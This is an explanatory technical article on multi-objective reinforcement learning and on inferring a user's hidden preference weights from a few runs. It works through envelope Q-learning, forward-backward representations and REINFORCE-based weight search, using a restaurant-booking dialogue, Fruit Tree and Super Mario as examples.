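# Inferring a User's Preference Weights from a Few Trajectories

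## What the agent knows and what it has to infer

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The standard form uses a single number as the reward, while multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several, one for each thing a user may care about, such as speed, cost or safety. The numbers are kept separate because people who agree on what matters often disagree on how much each thing matters. Such an agent can learn in advance how to act under every possible trade-off. To act for a particular user, it then needs that user's trade-off, which it has to infer from evidence unless the user states it.

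Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, illustrated the problem with a virtual assistant. Someone who wants an accurate weather report may put up with long answers and follow-up questions, while a driver who needs directions wants the shortest exchange that works. One of their experiments simulates a telephone line for restaurant bookings in Cambridge. The assistant loses one point for brevity with every turn and gains 20 points for success if the call succeeds. Designers typically average the two numbers and train on the result. Yang and colleagues point out that if a designer weights success too heavily, the assistant will annoy callers freely so long as the call succeeds. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object more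 broadly that engineers who fix the weights in advance are guessing at a decision that belongs to the people affected.

### Objectives, weights and scores

Each quantity measured separately is an objective. The vector reward, written r, lists one step's reward for each objective. An ordinary turn on the booking line has the reward (−1, 0). A trajectory, or run, is one complete sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, though many methods discount later ones. Without discounting, an eight-turn call that ends in a booking has the return (−8, 20).

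The user's preference weights, written w, are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Hayes and colleagues define each weight as the amount that one unit of its objective contributes to the total. The score, a single number for a step or a run, is then assumed to be the weighted sum of the vector reward:

score = w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the eight-turn call scores 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 20 = 6. Because the formula is a weighted sum, scoring each step and adding the scores gives the same result as scoring the whole run at once. For any fixed weights w, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

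Weights have meaning only relative to the units of the objectives. On the booking line, equal weights describe a caller who would trade 20 turns for one booking, which is not what we would usually mean by caring equally about brevity and success. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two driving routes. The city route scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights time twice as heavily as fuel still prefers the motorway, by −5.4 to −5.6, because the fuel saving outweighs the lost time. If time is measured in units a quarter as long and the weights stay the same, the city route scores higher.

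The linear assumption is also a claim about people. It implies that enough of one objective makes up for any shortfall in another, at a fixed exchange rate. Hayes and colleagues note that this is plausible when the objectives are goods that the user buys and sells at market prices. It does not fit a caller who refuses any assistant that fails more than one call in five, however quick it is. The assumption remains common, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adopts it too.

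### Which trade-offs are available

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the booking line had only five policies, with the invented averages below. The brevity weight is b, and the success weight is 1 − b.

| Policy | Turns | Calls that succeed | Return (brevity, success) | Scores highest when b is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 40% | (−3, 8) | above 0.75 |
| Short | 5 | 70% | (−5, 14) | between 0.45 and 0.75 |
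| Medium | 8 | 80% | (−8, 16) | never |
| Rambling | 9 | 75% | (−9, 15) | never |
| Thorough | 11 | 95% | (−11, 19) | below 0.45 |

Rambling is worse than Medium on both objectives, so nobody who likes brevity and success has a reason to choose it. The other four form the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable returns where no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Terse, Short and Thorough also belong to the convex coverage set, the part of the frontier that is best under at least one set of linear weights. Medium does not, because it beats Short only when b is below 0.4 and beats Thorough only when b is above 0.5, and b cannot be both.

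An assistant can fill the dent by randomising. If it tosses a coin before each call to choose between Short and Thorough, it averages eight turns and an 82.5 per cent success rate, which beats Medium outright. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, build on the general fact that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of randomised policies form a convex shape, which has no dents. They say a remaining difficulty is that one set of weights can have several best returns, and methods that use linear weights tend to find those at the corners of the shape. In the example, Short, Thorough and every mixture of them tie when b is 5/11, or about 0.45.

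Behaviour therefore changes in jumps as the weights change. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.7 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.44 to 0.47 cuts the average call from eleven turns to five. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn designers that doubling the reward for power output will not simply double the power.

### What is known and what is hidden

Yang and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the learning phase, the agent practises under many different weights to learn a single preference-conditioned policy, which takes both w and the current state as inputs and chooses actions to suit w. Chen and colleagues call it inefficient to train a separate policy for each w, since separate policies share nothing of what they learn. In the adaptation phase, the agent faces one user's weights. These may depend on the situation as well as the person. Chen and colleagues give the example of putting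 speed first in an emergency and energy saving first in routine operation.

At the start of adaptation, the agent knows the list of objectives and has a policy for every w, as good as its training allowed, but it doesn't know the user's w. Because the weights sum to one, it has to infer only one number when there are two objectives and five when there are six. Having so few numbers to infer is the main reason to hope that the agent can learn a user's trade-off from a handful of runs.

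Earlier work mostly relied on a person to state the weights, w, or to choose a policy directly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes three scenarios. In the known weights scenario, w is available before training. In the unknown weights scenario, w becomes available after training but before the agent acts. In decision support, w is never stated, and the user chooses from the available policies. Yang and colleagues allow for a user who states w, but they add a harder case in which w stays hidden and the agent must infer it. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar scenario, interactive decision support, in which the agent questions the user while it is still learning about its environment.

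### The evidence a user can give

The caller gives the simplest evidence by stating the preference weights, w, directly. The agent then feeds them into its policy and has nothing to infer, but few callers could say what their weight on brevity is.

A score gives the agent an equation. If the caller rates the eight-turn booking at 6, then −8b + 20(1 − b) = 6, so b must be 0.5. One rating is enough here only if the caller makes no errors and rates on the scale the formula assumes. A caller giving marks from one to ten is not using that scale. The agent must also know that the run returned (−8, 20). Yang and colleagues set a harder test, in which the agent receives only the scores during adaptation.

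A comparison between two runs or two policies gives an inequality, which *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) writes as w · V₁ > w · V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the average returns of the preferred policy and the rejected one. If a caller prefers an eleven-turn call with a booking to a three-turn call without one, the agent learns only that b is below about 0.71. A comparison is easier for the user to give than a number, but the agent learns less from it.

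In a demonstration the person performs the task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats this as a choice from all possible trajectories, so one demonstration implies many comparisons, since the run the person produced is at least as good, for that person, as every run they could have produced instead. A caller who took over the line and worked as Thorough does would show that b is no higher than about 0.45, provided they were choosing the best of the five policies. The paper treats physical corrections to a robot's path as choices too. It also replaces the inequalities with probabilities, so a single slip does not rule out the true weights. A person picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a more reliable chooser. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a reward learned from demonstrations of the best behaviour may rank the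 less good options wrongly.

### A narrow form of value learning

In value learning, an AI system learns what someone values from evidence, instead of having a programmer write it in. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a predefined list of relevant values. Their system first learns a reward function for each value, which defines what that value means in the setting at hand, and then learns how a particular agent weighs the values against each other. Inferring w covers only the weighing. The designers of the booking line have already decided that only brevity and success count, and that a successful call is worth 20 points, so w has no entry for courtesy even if a caller cares about it.

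*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses "value learning" only for learning how far a decision accords with each value. It calls learning a person's priorities among those values "value system estimation", so the agent's task here would be value system estimation rather than value learning. The stricter usage is helpful because it makes clear how much the designers have settled before the first call.

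Inverse reinforcement learning starts with less information. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building capable agents, two aims that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Their main obstacle was that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for this. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and two rewards that differ in substance may still make the same actions optimal in the observed environment. Using a fixed list of objectives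 with weights that sum to one rules out rescaling and, except in contrived cases, constant rewards. Different weights can still produce the same behaviour, as b = 0.5 and b = 0.7 do on the booking line.

The two problems overlap in places. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features. Their example was driving, where people find it hard to say exactly how they trade one consideration against another. The unknown weights in that combination are much the same as w. However, Abbeel and Ng learn from an expert's demonstrations, whereas Yang and colleagues use no demonstrations and begin adaptation with a policy already trained for every w.

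### Right weights and right behaviour

Abbeel and Ng also proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. An agent can therefore behave as the right weights would require without recovering them.

The two aims also need different measures of success. The natural measure for the weights is the distance between the estimate and the truth. For behaviour it is regret, which is the user's value under the best policy minus their value under the policy the agent chose. Low regret is the easier aim because it doesn't always require an accurate estimate, or even the best policy. Suppose the caller's true b is 0.7 and the agent estimates 0.5. The estimate is well off, but Short is the best policy at both values, so the regret is zero. If the true b is 0.44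 and the agent estimates 0.47, the estimate is much closer, but the agent chooses Short when Thorough is best. The regret is still only 0.16 points, because the two policies are nearly tied at that weight.

An error in the weights can be harmless, but only while the options stay the same. Suppose an engineer adds a sixth policy that takes four turns and succeeds in 62 per cent of calls. A caller with b = 0.7 is better off with the new policy, but an agent that still assumes b = 0.5 will stay with Short, so an error that made no difference before now matters. Reading the weights as a description of the caller, and not just as a setting that happens to work, requires the right numbers from the start. Yang and colleagues search for the weights whose policy earns the highest score, which tests behaviour, and then present those weights as the user's underlying preference. That inference is justified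 only if no other weights would have scored as well.

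## Training one policy for every set of weights

To test a guess at a user's weights, the agent needs a policy that suits the guess. If it had to train that policy from scratch, each guess could take millions of training steps. Yang and colleagues therefore do the long training before any user appears. Their agent for the video game Super Mario Bros. trained for up to 32,000 episodes in the learning phase, and then had 100 episodes to find a hidden set of weights. They note that 100 episodes are far too few to train even an ordinary agent with a single reward.

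### One policy per weighting, or one network

The simplest preparation is to train a separate policy for each of many weightings. Chen and colleagues did this for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot that trades speed against energy use, with 21 weightings spaced 0.05 apart. Each policy took 3 million training steps, for a total of 63 million. A single network that takes the weights w as an input reached similar returns with only 3 million. Training separate policies becomes impractical with more objectives, since six objectives at the same spacing allow 53,130 weightings.

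Many of those policies would be duplicates. On the booking line, for example, three policies are enough for all callers. Some methods therefore train only at the weights where the best known policies tie, because a new policy is most likely to be useful there. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, but finding the ties took too much computation with more than three objectives.

A single network avoids the search and applies what it learns from one weighting to others. But one set of parameters has to represent every policy, and it may represent some much better than others.

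### Envelope Q-learning

Yang and colleagues train their network with a method they call envelope Q-learning. It extends Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

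The maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ, a number just below one, makes later rewards count for less.

The envelope method makes the Q-value a vector with one entry per objective, and it makes w an input. Q(s, a, w) is then the predicted vector return from taking a in s and afterwards acting to suit w. The target becomes:

r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* are the a′ and w′ that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

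The search covers other weights w′ as well as the next actions, but it scores every candidate with the original w. The scalarized update, the leading earlier method, searches only over actions.

Suppose a caller has a brevity weight of b = 0.6. For the rest of the call, the network's best prediction under b = 0.6 is a return of (−8, 16), which this caller would score at 1.6. While practising for b = 0.5, the agent has already found a quicker way to finish, with a return of (−5, 14), which the same caller would score at 2.6. The scalarized update cannot use the quicker ending and bases its target on the 1.6. The envelope update can use it, and sets the target to (−6, 14) after adding −1 for the current turn, with no discounting. This is possible only because the network predicts vectors. If it had kept just the 4.5 that a b = 0.5 caller would give the quicker ending, the agent could not have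 worked out how a caller with different weights would score it.

Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent draws random weights w and plays an episode, usually taking the action with the highest w · Q and sometimes a random one.
2. It stores each transition, meaning the state, the action, the vector reward and the next state.
3. It draws a batch of stored transitions and a fresh sample of weights, and pairs every transition with every set of weights.
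4. It computes the target for each pair, searching over all actions but only over the sampled weights.
5. It adjusts the network to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

The pairing in step 3 is valid because the weights affect which action the agent picks but not how the environment responds. A turn played for an impatient caller is therefore equally useful for training the policy to serve a patient one. On the booking line, pairing each of the 64 transitions in a batch with 32 sets of weights gave 2,048 pairs.

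Step 5 uses two measures of error, or losses. The first is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target vector. It penalises errors in every objective, but it is hard to minimise because the best vector jumps from one solution to another as w changes. The second is the difference between the two vectors' weighted totals. It has fewer false minima, but it can be zero even when the vectors differ. At b = 0.5, the returns (−8, 20) and (0, 12) both score 6. Training starts with the vector loss alone and shifts gradually to the weighted one, so the network first learns to predict realistic returns and then to match the score.

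### What the proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the envelope update is a contraction. They define the distance between two Q-functions as the largest difference in their weighted totals over all states, actions and weights. Applying the update to both functions leaves them at most γ times as far apart. The update leaves the optimal Q-function's weighted totals unchanged, so each application brings the totals of any starting guess closer to them. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the error to less than 1 per cent of its original size. The guarantee covers only the weighted totals, so where two solutions tie, as Short and Thorough do at b = 5/11, repeated updates may settle on either one's vector.

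The proof assumes that the agent applies the update exactly, for every state, action and set of weights. In practice the agent fits a neural network to a batch of samples and searches only the weights it has drawn. Yang and colleagues give a bound for such approximate updates. If the result always stays within ε of the exact update, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 times ε when γ = 0.99. However, the update must stay within ε for every state, action and set of weights, and the training procedure doesn't check this. The update error is most likely to be large for states and weights that the agent has rarely sampled.

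### The 2019 comparison

Yang and colleagues tested the envelope update against the scalarized one on four tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades time against treasure value on a small grid with ten treasures. In Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent descends a tree to pick one fruit, and the objectives are the amounts of six nutrients in it. Every fruit is the best choice under some set of weights. For these two tasks, the table gives the coverage ratio, which combines the share of the agent's solutions that belong to the convex coverage set with the share of that set the agent found, and is 1 at best. For the other two tasks, it gives the average score over random weights.

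| Task | Scalarized | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (coverage) | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit Tree, depth 6, 64 fruits (coverage) | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit Tree, depth 7, 128 fruits (coverage) | 0.683 | 0.800 |
| Booking line (average score) | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario (average score) | 162.7 | 321.2 |

Deep Sea Treasure was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The booking result is closer than it looks, since both averages have a standard deviation of 0.22. A single fixed policy, trained with a brevity weight of 0.8, averaged 2.53, which was better than the scalarized network, even though that network could adapt to each caller. Taking w as an input evidently helps little if the network has not matched its policies to the right weights. In Super Mario, the size of the advantage depended on the user's weights. The envelope agent scored 600.9 against 317.1 when the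 weight was split between forward progress and time, but only 319.7 against 301.7 when all five objectives had equal weight.

The drop at depth 7 matters most for inference. Since every fruit belongs to the coverage set, the ratio can be converted into the number of fruits found. With the same 5,000 training episodes, the envelope agent found about 62 of the 64 fruits at depth 6, but only about 85 of the 128 at depth 7. It missed roughly a third of the fruits at depth 7, so users who would have liked those fruits best could not get them. Drawing 128 sets of weights per update instead of 32 raised the coverage only to 0.82.

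The 2019 method is still strong on small problems. When Chen and colleagues reran it for their 2026 paper, it averaged 5.07 on Fruit Tree, where the best possible average was 5.08. The method is harder to apply to robots whose motors accept a continuous range of settings, because the agent cannot compare every action.

### Successor features and forward-backward representations

A second line of research began with work on how an agent can reuse its learning when the reward changes. Its basic tool is the successor feature, the discounted total of a feature that the agent expects to accumulate under a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum φ · z of the features φ, with weights z, then the policy's value is ψ · z, the same weighted sum of the successor features ψ. On the booking line, where the features are the two objectives, ψ is the same as the vector Q-value.

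If the agent knows ψ for a policy, it can compute that policy's value under any new weights z with a single multiplication. If it has several policies, it can pick, in each state, the action with the highest ψ · z under any of them. The combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals, though Chen and colleagues note that it may not be optimal. To get an optimal policy, the agent has to train with z as an input, learn ψ(s, a, z), and choose the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) guarantees that this policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The guarantee requires perfect training and doesn't cover rewards for anything outside the feature list, such as courtesy on the booking line.

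In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) had the agent learn the features too. They start from the successor measure, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state and action. Multiplying each of these numbers by the corresponding reward and summing gives the Q-value for any reward function. The full measure would be enormous, so they approximate it with two learned vectors. The forward vector F(s, a, z) represents the agent's current state and action and the policy it follows, and the backward vector B(s′, a′) represents a state and action it may reach. Their dot product estimates the discounted number of visits.

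The agent learns both vectors without seeing any rewards. When someone supplies a reward function R, the agent averages B × R over its stored experience to obtain z. It then chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, without further training or planning. If the training was perfect, this policy is optimal for any reward. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that these forward-backward representations have outperformed successor features across a wider range of settings.

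*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that perfect training is impossible in most problems. An exact factorisation needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs, which is 440 for a grid of 110 squares with four moves. Shorter vectors always leave some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount. The contraction argument also fails, because F and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circularity by learning the vectors for one fixed policy and then improving on that policy once. This raised the performance achieved without further training by an average of 24 per cent across ten test domains.

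*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) adds that forward-backward features need not be the best when the designer already knows which rewards are likely, and that the framework assumes the reward is fully known at test time. When a user's weights are hidden, the agent still has to estimate w before it can compute z.

### Combining the two in MORL-FB

In a multi-objective problem, the designer knows which rewards are likely, because they are weighted sums of the listed objectives. Chen and colleagues use this knowledge in MORL-FB, which adapts the forward-backward method to several objectives. The original method draws z at random during training, and most of these values are far from any that a user's weights would produce. MORL-FB instead draws random weights w and computes z from a batch of stored transitions, as it would for a user with those weights. Because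 every batch is different, the same w gives a slightly different z each time, so the network trains on a range of related rewards as well as the exact weighted sums.

MORL-FB also adds a Q-learning loss based on the vector rewards the agent observes. On Ant3d, a simulated four-legged robot with three objectives, the full method averaged a score of 3,430. It scored 1,230 without the guided choice of z and −1,010 without the Q-learning loss.

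The next table gives average scores over random weights on six simulated robots. The digit in each name is the number of objectives. The strongest competing method was either Q-Pensieve, a single-network method that reuses earlier snapshots of its policy, or GPI-LS, which combines several policies through their successor features.

| Robot | Original forward-backward | Strongest rival | MORL-FB |
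|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah2d | 1,260 | 6,850 (Q-Pensieve) | 7,690 |
| Walker2d | 290 | 1,920 (GPI-LS) | 1,870 |
| Hopper3d | 10 | 1,820 (Q-Pensieve) | 2,360 |
| Ant3d | 10 | 1,810 (Q-Pensieve) | 3,430 |
| Humanoid2d | 244 | 451 (Q-Pensieve) | 813 |
| Humanoid5d | 550 | 720 (GPI-LS) | 1,110 |

MORL-FB leads on every robot except Walker2d, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. Envelope Q-learning scores slightly higher on the two small tasks from 2019, with 5.07 against 5.01 on Fruit Tree and 6.53 against 6.43 on Deep Sea Treasure.

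Chen and colleagues also trained on only the one-hot weights, which put everything on a single objective, and one equal weighting, then tested on the full range. On Ant3d, MORL-FB lost about 9 per cent of its score and Q-Pensieve lost 73 per cent. The gap was smaller elsewhere, and on Hopper3d both lost only about 5 per cent. It seems that learning how the environment works, separately from the rewards, can help an agent handle weights it never trained on, but how much it helps varies a good deal from task to task.

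The method can also handle an objective that was missing from training. After training on Hopper with two objectives, speed and control cost, MORL-FB scored 1,770 on the three-objective version, which adds jump height. Training on all three gave 2,360. The designer still has to supply a formula for the new objective, so this would help with courtesy only if someone had found a way to measure it.

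### Learning from recorded runs

All of these multi-objective methods let the agent practise in its environment. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the 2019 team) instead introduces FP2, a policy trained entirely from recorded trajectories. Its network learns to turn random noise into a short sequence of states and actions that suits the given weights. FP2 learns first from a large collection of good and bad runs, then from the best of those runs, and finally, if necessary, from a few runs for new weights or a new robot.

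The main comparison is between FP2 and MODULI, an earlier method of the same general kind, on six simulated robots. FP2 improved hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a method's solutions match or beat, by a median of 0.98 per cent. It improved sparsity, which reflects the gaps between neighbouring solutions, by a median of 29.44 per cent. FP2 thus mostly fills gaps in the frontier and barely moves it outwards. Having fewer gaps is useful for an agent that will later have to search among weights.

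FP2 also handles weights it was not trained on. In one test, the researchers withheld 30 per cent of the weight range. There, FP2 without extra training achieved a higher hypervolume on all six robots than a new network trained for 1,000 steps on the withheld data. Giving FP2 the same 1,000 steps usually raised its hypervolume slightly, but slightly lowered it on the Hopper robot. FP2 also adapted to an unfamiliar robot faster than a new network did, but the researchers have not yet established whether this was due to knowledge of trade-offs or just general experience of controlling robots.

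The recordings do not cover every user's weights. In the two-objective Hopper data, the weight on the first objective runs only from 0.32 to 0.56. A user who cares about only one objective is far outside that range, so the policy has to extrapolate for them.

### How poor training misleads inference

Poor training in one region of weights reduces performance for users in that region, and if w is hidden rather than stated by the user, it can also corrupt the estimate of w. Suppose a caller to the booking line has b = 0.3 and would be best served by Thorough, which they would score at 10.0. The network was trained poorly for patient callers, so it produces Rambling for any b below 0.45, and this caller scores Rambling at 7.8. An agent that judges weights by how well their policies perform will also try b = 0.6, get Short, and see a score of 8.3. It will wrongly conclude that the caller puts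 more weight on brevity than on success.

Yang and colleagues attribute the inexact weights their agent inferred in Super Mario partly to this kind of error. Researchers usually report averages, which can hide the error because a network may do well on average over all weights but badly for a small range of them. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the mean of the lowest tenth of scores. MORL-FB's was 7,124 on HalfCheetah2d, not far below its overall average of 7,690. This check is imperfect, since some weights give low scores even under the best possible policy.

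An agent that can see the vector rewards can avoid this problem by solving for w from the scores, as in the equation for the eight-turn call. That equation holds whether the call was handled well or badly. An agent that only compares total scores can't avoid the problem, even with more calls. Short really does score higher than Rambling for this caller, so each further trial makes the wrong answer look more certain.

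## Finding the weights by trial and error

When a user's preference weights are hidden, Yang and colleagues have the agent search for them. It tries a set of weights, runs the matching policy, and shifts its guess towards weights that scored well. The network stays fixed, and the agent adjusts only the preference weights it feeds in.

### The procedure

The agent draws its trial weights from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. This has one mean per objective, μ₁ to μₘ, and the means are non-negative and sum to one. The standard deviation σ is the same for every objective and never changes. Yang and colleagues cut off the negative part of the Gaussian and rescale each draw so that the weights sum to one. The agent then repeats four steps:

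1. It draws weights w from the Gaussian.
2. It runs the fixed policy with w as the input.
3. It records the score of the run, without seeing the vector reward behind it.
4. It moves the means towards draws that scored well and away from draws that scored badly.

The final means are its estimate of the user's weights. Formally, the agent looks for the means that maximise

J(μ) = E[w ~ D(μ, σ)] E[τ ~ Π(w)] Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

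Here D(μ, σ) is the truncated Gaussian, Π(w) is the policy with input w, τ is a run of that policy, and rₜ is the score at step t. The inner average is over the random variation between runs, and the outer one is over the draws of w. The user's true weights enter the formula only through rₜ, and no term measures how far μ is from those weights.

For step 4, Yang and colleagues combine stochastic search, which tries candidates at random, with REINFORCE, a standard way to improve the settings of a random process from its results alone. They don't explain how, and they don't give values for σ, the step size, the number of draws per update or the starting means. Yang's code page, *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, has example commands for training the policies but none for this search.

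The Gaussian's σ is fixed, so its width is the same after 100 episodes as after one and doesn't show how unsure the agent is. The agent ends with a single estimate and no measure of confidence. Some newer methods provide more than a single estimate. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) learns a distribution of preferences from people's choices, using a gradient estimate from the same family as REINFORCE. Hudson and colleagues argue that single estimates are unsuitable for decisions that have to guard against bad outcomes. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a probabilistic belief over the weights, which it updates as priorities change. However, that agent learns from vector returns, which give it more information than scores do.

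### One update on the booking line

Suppose a caller has a brevity weight of b = 0.6. This caller would score Thorough at 1.0 on average, Short at 2.6 and Terse at 1.4. The agent starts with a mean of 0.40 for b, and we can set σ to 0.1 and the step size α to 0.01. The REINFORCE update is

new μ = μ + α × average of [(score − baseline) × (w − μ) / σ²]

This ignores the truncation, which hardly matters this far from 0 and 1. The baseline is there to reduce noise, and a good choice is the average score of the other draws. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline in a later search of the same kind. Here is the update with four draws and average scores for each policy.

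| Trial b | Policy | Score | Score minus baseline | Trial b minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Thorough | 1.0 | −1.07 | −0.10 | 0.107 |
| 0.38 | Thorough | 1.0 | −1.07 | −0.02 | 0.021 |
| 0.48 | Short | 2.6 | 1.07 | 0.08 | 0.085 |
| 0.52 | Short | 2.6 | 1.07 | 0.12 | 0.128 |

The products average 0.085. Since σ² and α are both 0.01, dividing by σ² and multiplying by α leaves this unchanged, so the mean rises from 0.40 to about 0.485. All four draws contribute to the increase because the low ones scored badly and the high ones scored well.

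Real calls vary more, because a single call either ends in a booking or doesn't. This caller would give 1.4 to a successful Thorough call, 5.0 to a successful Short call and −3.0 to a failed one. If the call at b = 0.52 fails and the other three succeed, the same calculation moves the mean down to about 0.33, away from the true value. Short fails in 30 per cent of calls, so this would happen often. More draws per update would reduce the effect of luck, but they would use up the few episodes available.

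Even with unlimited calls, the search would not settle on the caller's true weight. Once nearly every draw falls between 0.45 and 0.75, the agent nearly always runs Short, and the score barely depends on the draw. The search is then pushed only weakly, away from whichever edge of the range loses more points when crossed. For a caller with b = 0.5, running Terse instead of Short loses 2.0 points and running Thorough loses only 0.5, so the mean with the highest expected score is about 0.56. This mean depends on σ as well as on the caller.

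### Fruit Tree: six objectives, 15 episodes

Yang and colleagues first tested the search on six versions of Fruit Tree with 64 fruits. Each version had hidden one-hot weights, so the score was simply the amount of one nutrient in the fruit. The agent had 15 episodes to find out which nutrient it was. The published results, which Yang and colleagues give to four decimal places, are:

| The only nutrient that counts | Inferred weight on it | Largest weight on another nutrient |
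|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.96 | 0.04 (fats) |
| Carbohydrates | 0.91 | 0.09 (water) |
| Fats | 0.95 | 0.05 (protein) |
| Vitamins | 0.75 | 0.14 (protein) |
| Minerals | 0.75 | 0.16 (water) |
| Water | 0.95 | 0.05 (carbohydrates) |

The largest weight is on the right nutrient all six times, which has a 1 in 46,656 chance of happening by random guessing. The average weight on the right nutrient is 0.88, compared with 0.17 if the weights were equal. The agent can't have found these weights by trying every fruit, because 15 episodes reach fewer than a quarter of them.

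The task does suit this kind of search. Nothing random happens on the way to a fruit, so a single run is enough to score a set of weights. The network had also learned to reach nearly all the fruits. Yang and colleagues scale each fruit's six nutrient amounts so that their squares sum to one, which makes the best fruit for any weights the one whose nutrient proportions are closest to those of the weights. Trial weights closer to the true ones therefore tend to lead to higher scores, so a search that moves uphill can make steady progress.

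### Super Mario: five objectives, 100 episodes

The second test used the first stage of Super Mario Bros. The five objectives were forward progress, a small penalty for time, a large penalty for losing a life, coins, and enemies eliminated. Because the agent's input is screen images, Yang and colleagues switched to a version of their method that learns the probability of each move directly. They made five variants of the game, each counting only one objective, and gave the agent 100 episodes for each. The last column of the table shows the results of the same search with the scalarized network, the main baseline in the training experiments.

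| The only objective that counts | Progress | Time | Life | Coins | Enemies | Scalarized: weight on the right objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Time | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Life | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Coins | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Enemies | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

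The largest weight falls on the right objective in three of the five games. In the coins and progress games, the right objective gets about three times the weight of the next. In the life game, life has the largest weight, but it is only 0.35.

In the time game, the search gave time a weight of 0.22 and ranked life higher. In the enemies game, it gave enemies 0.23 and coins 0.39. Guessing 0.20 for every objective would have done about as well. The straight-line distance from that guess to the true weights is 0.89 in both games, compared with 0.87 for the search in the time game and 0.90 in the enemies game. Random guessing would pick the right objective in at least three of five games about 6 per cent of the time.

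Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights in both tests as "concentrated on the diagonal", meaning the cells where the row and column are the same objective, and they take this as a sign of good alignment with the true preferences. The description is fair for Fruit Tree but less so for Super Mario, where the diagonal averages 0.41, about twice what equal weights would give, and only 0.27 when progress and coins are excluded. The game they use as an example, the coin game, has the best result of the five.

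The paper's comparison with the scalarized network is better supported. The scalarized network gave its largest weight to the wrong objective in all five games, and its average weight on the right objective was 0.13, worse than guessing 0.20. In the time, life and enemies games, it gave the right objective the smallest weight. In every game, the envelope network gave the right objective more weight than the scalarized network did.

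### Where the errors come from

Yang and colleagues blame the inexact weights partly on imperfect training, which can match weights to the wrong policies. They also suggest that even with a perfect network, similar weights may lead to policies with the same expected returns.

The scalarized results support the idea that imperfect policies are the cause. With the same number of episodes and a different network, the average weight on the right objective fell from 0.41 to 0.13. The network may also handle one-hot weights especially poorly. If training draws five weights evenly from all possible combinations, only one draw in 2,000 puts more than 0.9 on a single objective, so the agent would have had little training on weights like those of the users in this test.

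Ties between neighbouring weights could explain why the search stopped at 0.96 for protein or 0.70 for coins. They explain the time game's result less convincingly, because the estimate there is far from the true weights. A tie would require the policy for someone who cares only about time to score about the same as the policy for someone who cares about everything almost equally.

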